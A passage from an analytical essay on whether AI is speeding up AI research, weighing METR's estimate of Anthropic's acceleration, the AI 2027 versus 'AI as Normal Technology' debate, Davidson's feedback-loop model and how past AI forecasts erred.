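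METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers together doesn't settle this, because it could be an average of one company that sped up and others that did not. But a late switch to reasoning training should lead to a new steady pace, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should keep increasing the pace. The models of 2027 will be better evidence about the cause than those of 2026.

A total can also grow at an increasing rate when none of its parts do. In the spring of 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd examined the revenue of leading AI companies in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. If one company earns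 $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

Larger models are another rival explanation for the faster progress. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this matched the data quite well. The fit depends on a guess about which unnamed internal models belong to the Mythos family, but it shows how much the estimated size of a lasting speed-up can depend on where someone draws the trend lines.

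### Would more openness settle it?

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason for secrecy gets stronger as the methods become more valuable, so outsiders may see less of the evidence when it matters most. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that METR's staff interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees but could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

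Publishing the redacted evidence in full might not end the disagreement. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

A company could easily publish some useful facts that would tell competitors little. For example, after Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

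Controlled experiments could separate AI from other causes, if enough people agreed to work without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to work either always or never with AI, so that nobody could hold back the tasks where AI helps most. But then even more programmers might refuse to join, and the experiment would need more of them to detect the same effect. An AI company could instead give randomly chosen teams last year's model for a month. Researchers might accept that more readily than having no AI at all, though a company competing with rivals has little reason to slow down some of its teams.

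A threshold set in advance can shorten a dispute, even if it doesn't end it. According to Cotra, Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Days later, Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. They disagreed about a matter of months, whereas Solow and the defenders of computers had disagreed for more than a decade.

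### Does AI have to spread through the economy first?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think electricity is a good precedent for AI. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, at a pace set by how fast people and organisations can adopt it. They also doubt that a laboratory could build AI that matches the best people at nearly everything just by improving its own models. They think such a system would have to learn from real-world use, which would limit the speed of progress.

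In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) expected much faster change. In their scenario, AI takes over AI research inside a few companies, and progress then accelerates sharply before most of the economy has reorganised. Their group, the AI Futures Project, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which rejects both slow diffusion and strict speed limits on progress.

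The AI 2027 argument is clearly stronger than the dynamo comparison in one respect. An AI company makes the tool, uses it and profits from the improvement, whereas factory owners and toolmakers each waited for the other to invest. The AI company still needs chips and electricity from other companies.

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, divides the feedback loop into three steps:

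1. Better AI does more of the research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, unless experiments run short of computing power.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

AI progress accelerates only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose one AI improvement takes 12 months and lets a company do 1.5 times as much research a month. If the next improvement of the same size needs 1.3 times as much research, it takes 12 × 1.3 ÷ 1.5 = 10.4 months, and progress accelerates. If it needs 1.7 times as much, it takes 13.6 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work.

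After METR's report, Davidson thought the first step was much stronger than he had believed and the third a little stronger. To people who deny that AI caused the recent acceleration, he replied that if labour didn't increase much, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the third step instead. Shortages of computing power could still weaken the second step, so he concluded that it "could go either way". Even without an accelerating loop, he expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times as fast.

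Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy and Davidson about the laboratories, so slow growth in national productivity would not refute Davidson.

### What would change their minds?

In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the AI 2027 authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of the July 2025 workshop where participants kept talking past each other. Some of the future co-authors spent two days there looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none.

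That failure helps explain why the dispute is hard to settle. If two theories predict the same thing for the next few years, the d in the log-odds formula is zero, so no amount of data from those years can favour either theory.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years. They define strong AGI as AI that does virtually everything at least as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively. High benchmark scores would not persuade them, because they think benchmarks are poor measures of real work. AI 2027 treats some of the same benchmarks as important evidence. Its authors did not name an equivalent result that would change their minds. Both sides promised to develop measures that could tell the two futures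 apart.

According to a participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This test has a deadline, which is rare in the dispute, but people can still disagree about what counts as "fairly general-purpose".

Both sides predicted that, before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would speed it up "but not dramatically so", because other parts would hold it back. That prediction came into question a year later, when METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, a speed that counts as dramatic under Anthropic's own policy.

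The AI 2027 authors responded within five days. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of their model's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. They changed their forecasts quickly, but Kokotajlo's had been moving for some time, and not always in the same direction:

| When he made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median date |
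|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The last two milestones are points at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers, or all its human researchers, than its AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the April change, including new data on how fast AI's task lengths were growing. A new model had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

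By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were looking for measures other than task length. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admitted that nobody knew what task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers. Economists in the 1990s argued about one official productivity series, but experts on AI can also disagree about which series to use.

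### How have observers of AI erred so far?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd checked 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Todd found that the people with the best record of forecasting world events had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts had also predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had predicted slightly faster progress.

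| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Best forecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

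The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November.

Todd's explanation for his own errors closely resembles what happened to economists after 1995. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he corrected this by the end of 2025, a delay of a little over a year, compared with about five years for American productivity.

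Some groups of forecasters did fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at an earlier survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were also fairly close, though respondents underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable parts of their scenario were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

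Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI progress will soon return to its older, slower trend. They are weaker evidence about AI-accelerated research, because they cover what models can do rather than why they improved. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, whereas the optimists of the 1980s had been wrong about the economy.

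### How many years?

People could agree within a year or two that AI progress has sped up, provided it stays near twice its old pace and the speedup is visible in public models. If progress slows to 1.2 times the old pace, the disagreement could last more than a decade.

Agreement on the cause will probably take longer, perhaps two to five years, because a few companies hold the best evidence. A steady rise in the pace of progress, or a good experiment inside one of these companies, could shorten that time considerably.

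The argument about whether the feedback loop leads to an explosion could last until the mid-2030s, because Narayanan and Kapoor's main test runs for ten years. It could end sooner if AI researchers surpass human ones. Suppose an optimist gives this a 70% chance in 2027 and a sceptic gives it 5%. If it happens, the odds shift towards the optimist by a factor of 0.70 ÷ 0.05 = 14. If it doesn't, they shift towards the sceptic by a factor of only 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3. One missed date would therefore not refute the optimists, who could set a later one.

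Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift these dates a lot. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks plans should allow for both that and a longer wait.

### What can one successful technology tell us?

A single case can't show how much the length of such disputes varies. Even if economists argued about computers for 13 years, disputes about other technologies might typically last 3 years or 30.

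The comparison also relies on cases selected for their success. People remember the computer productivity paradox because productivity growth eventually picked up, and David chose the dynamo because electricity had transformed factories. Suppose ten technologies were each expected to be revolutionary but showed no clear gain after 15 years, and two of them later succeeded. A historian who studies only those two will find that the gains took more than 15 years to appear, but someone judging any one of the ten in year 15 should give it only a 20% chance of success.

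AI has its own example in the Lisp machines that companies bought in the 1980s, which were expensive computers designed for the AI programs of the time. The market for them collapsed in 1987, the year of Solow's review, and never recovered.
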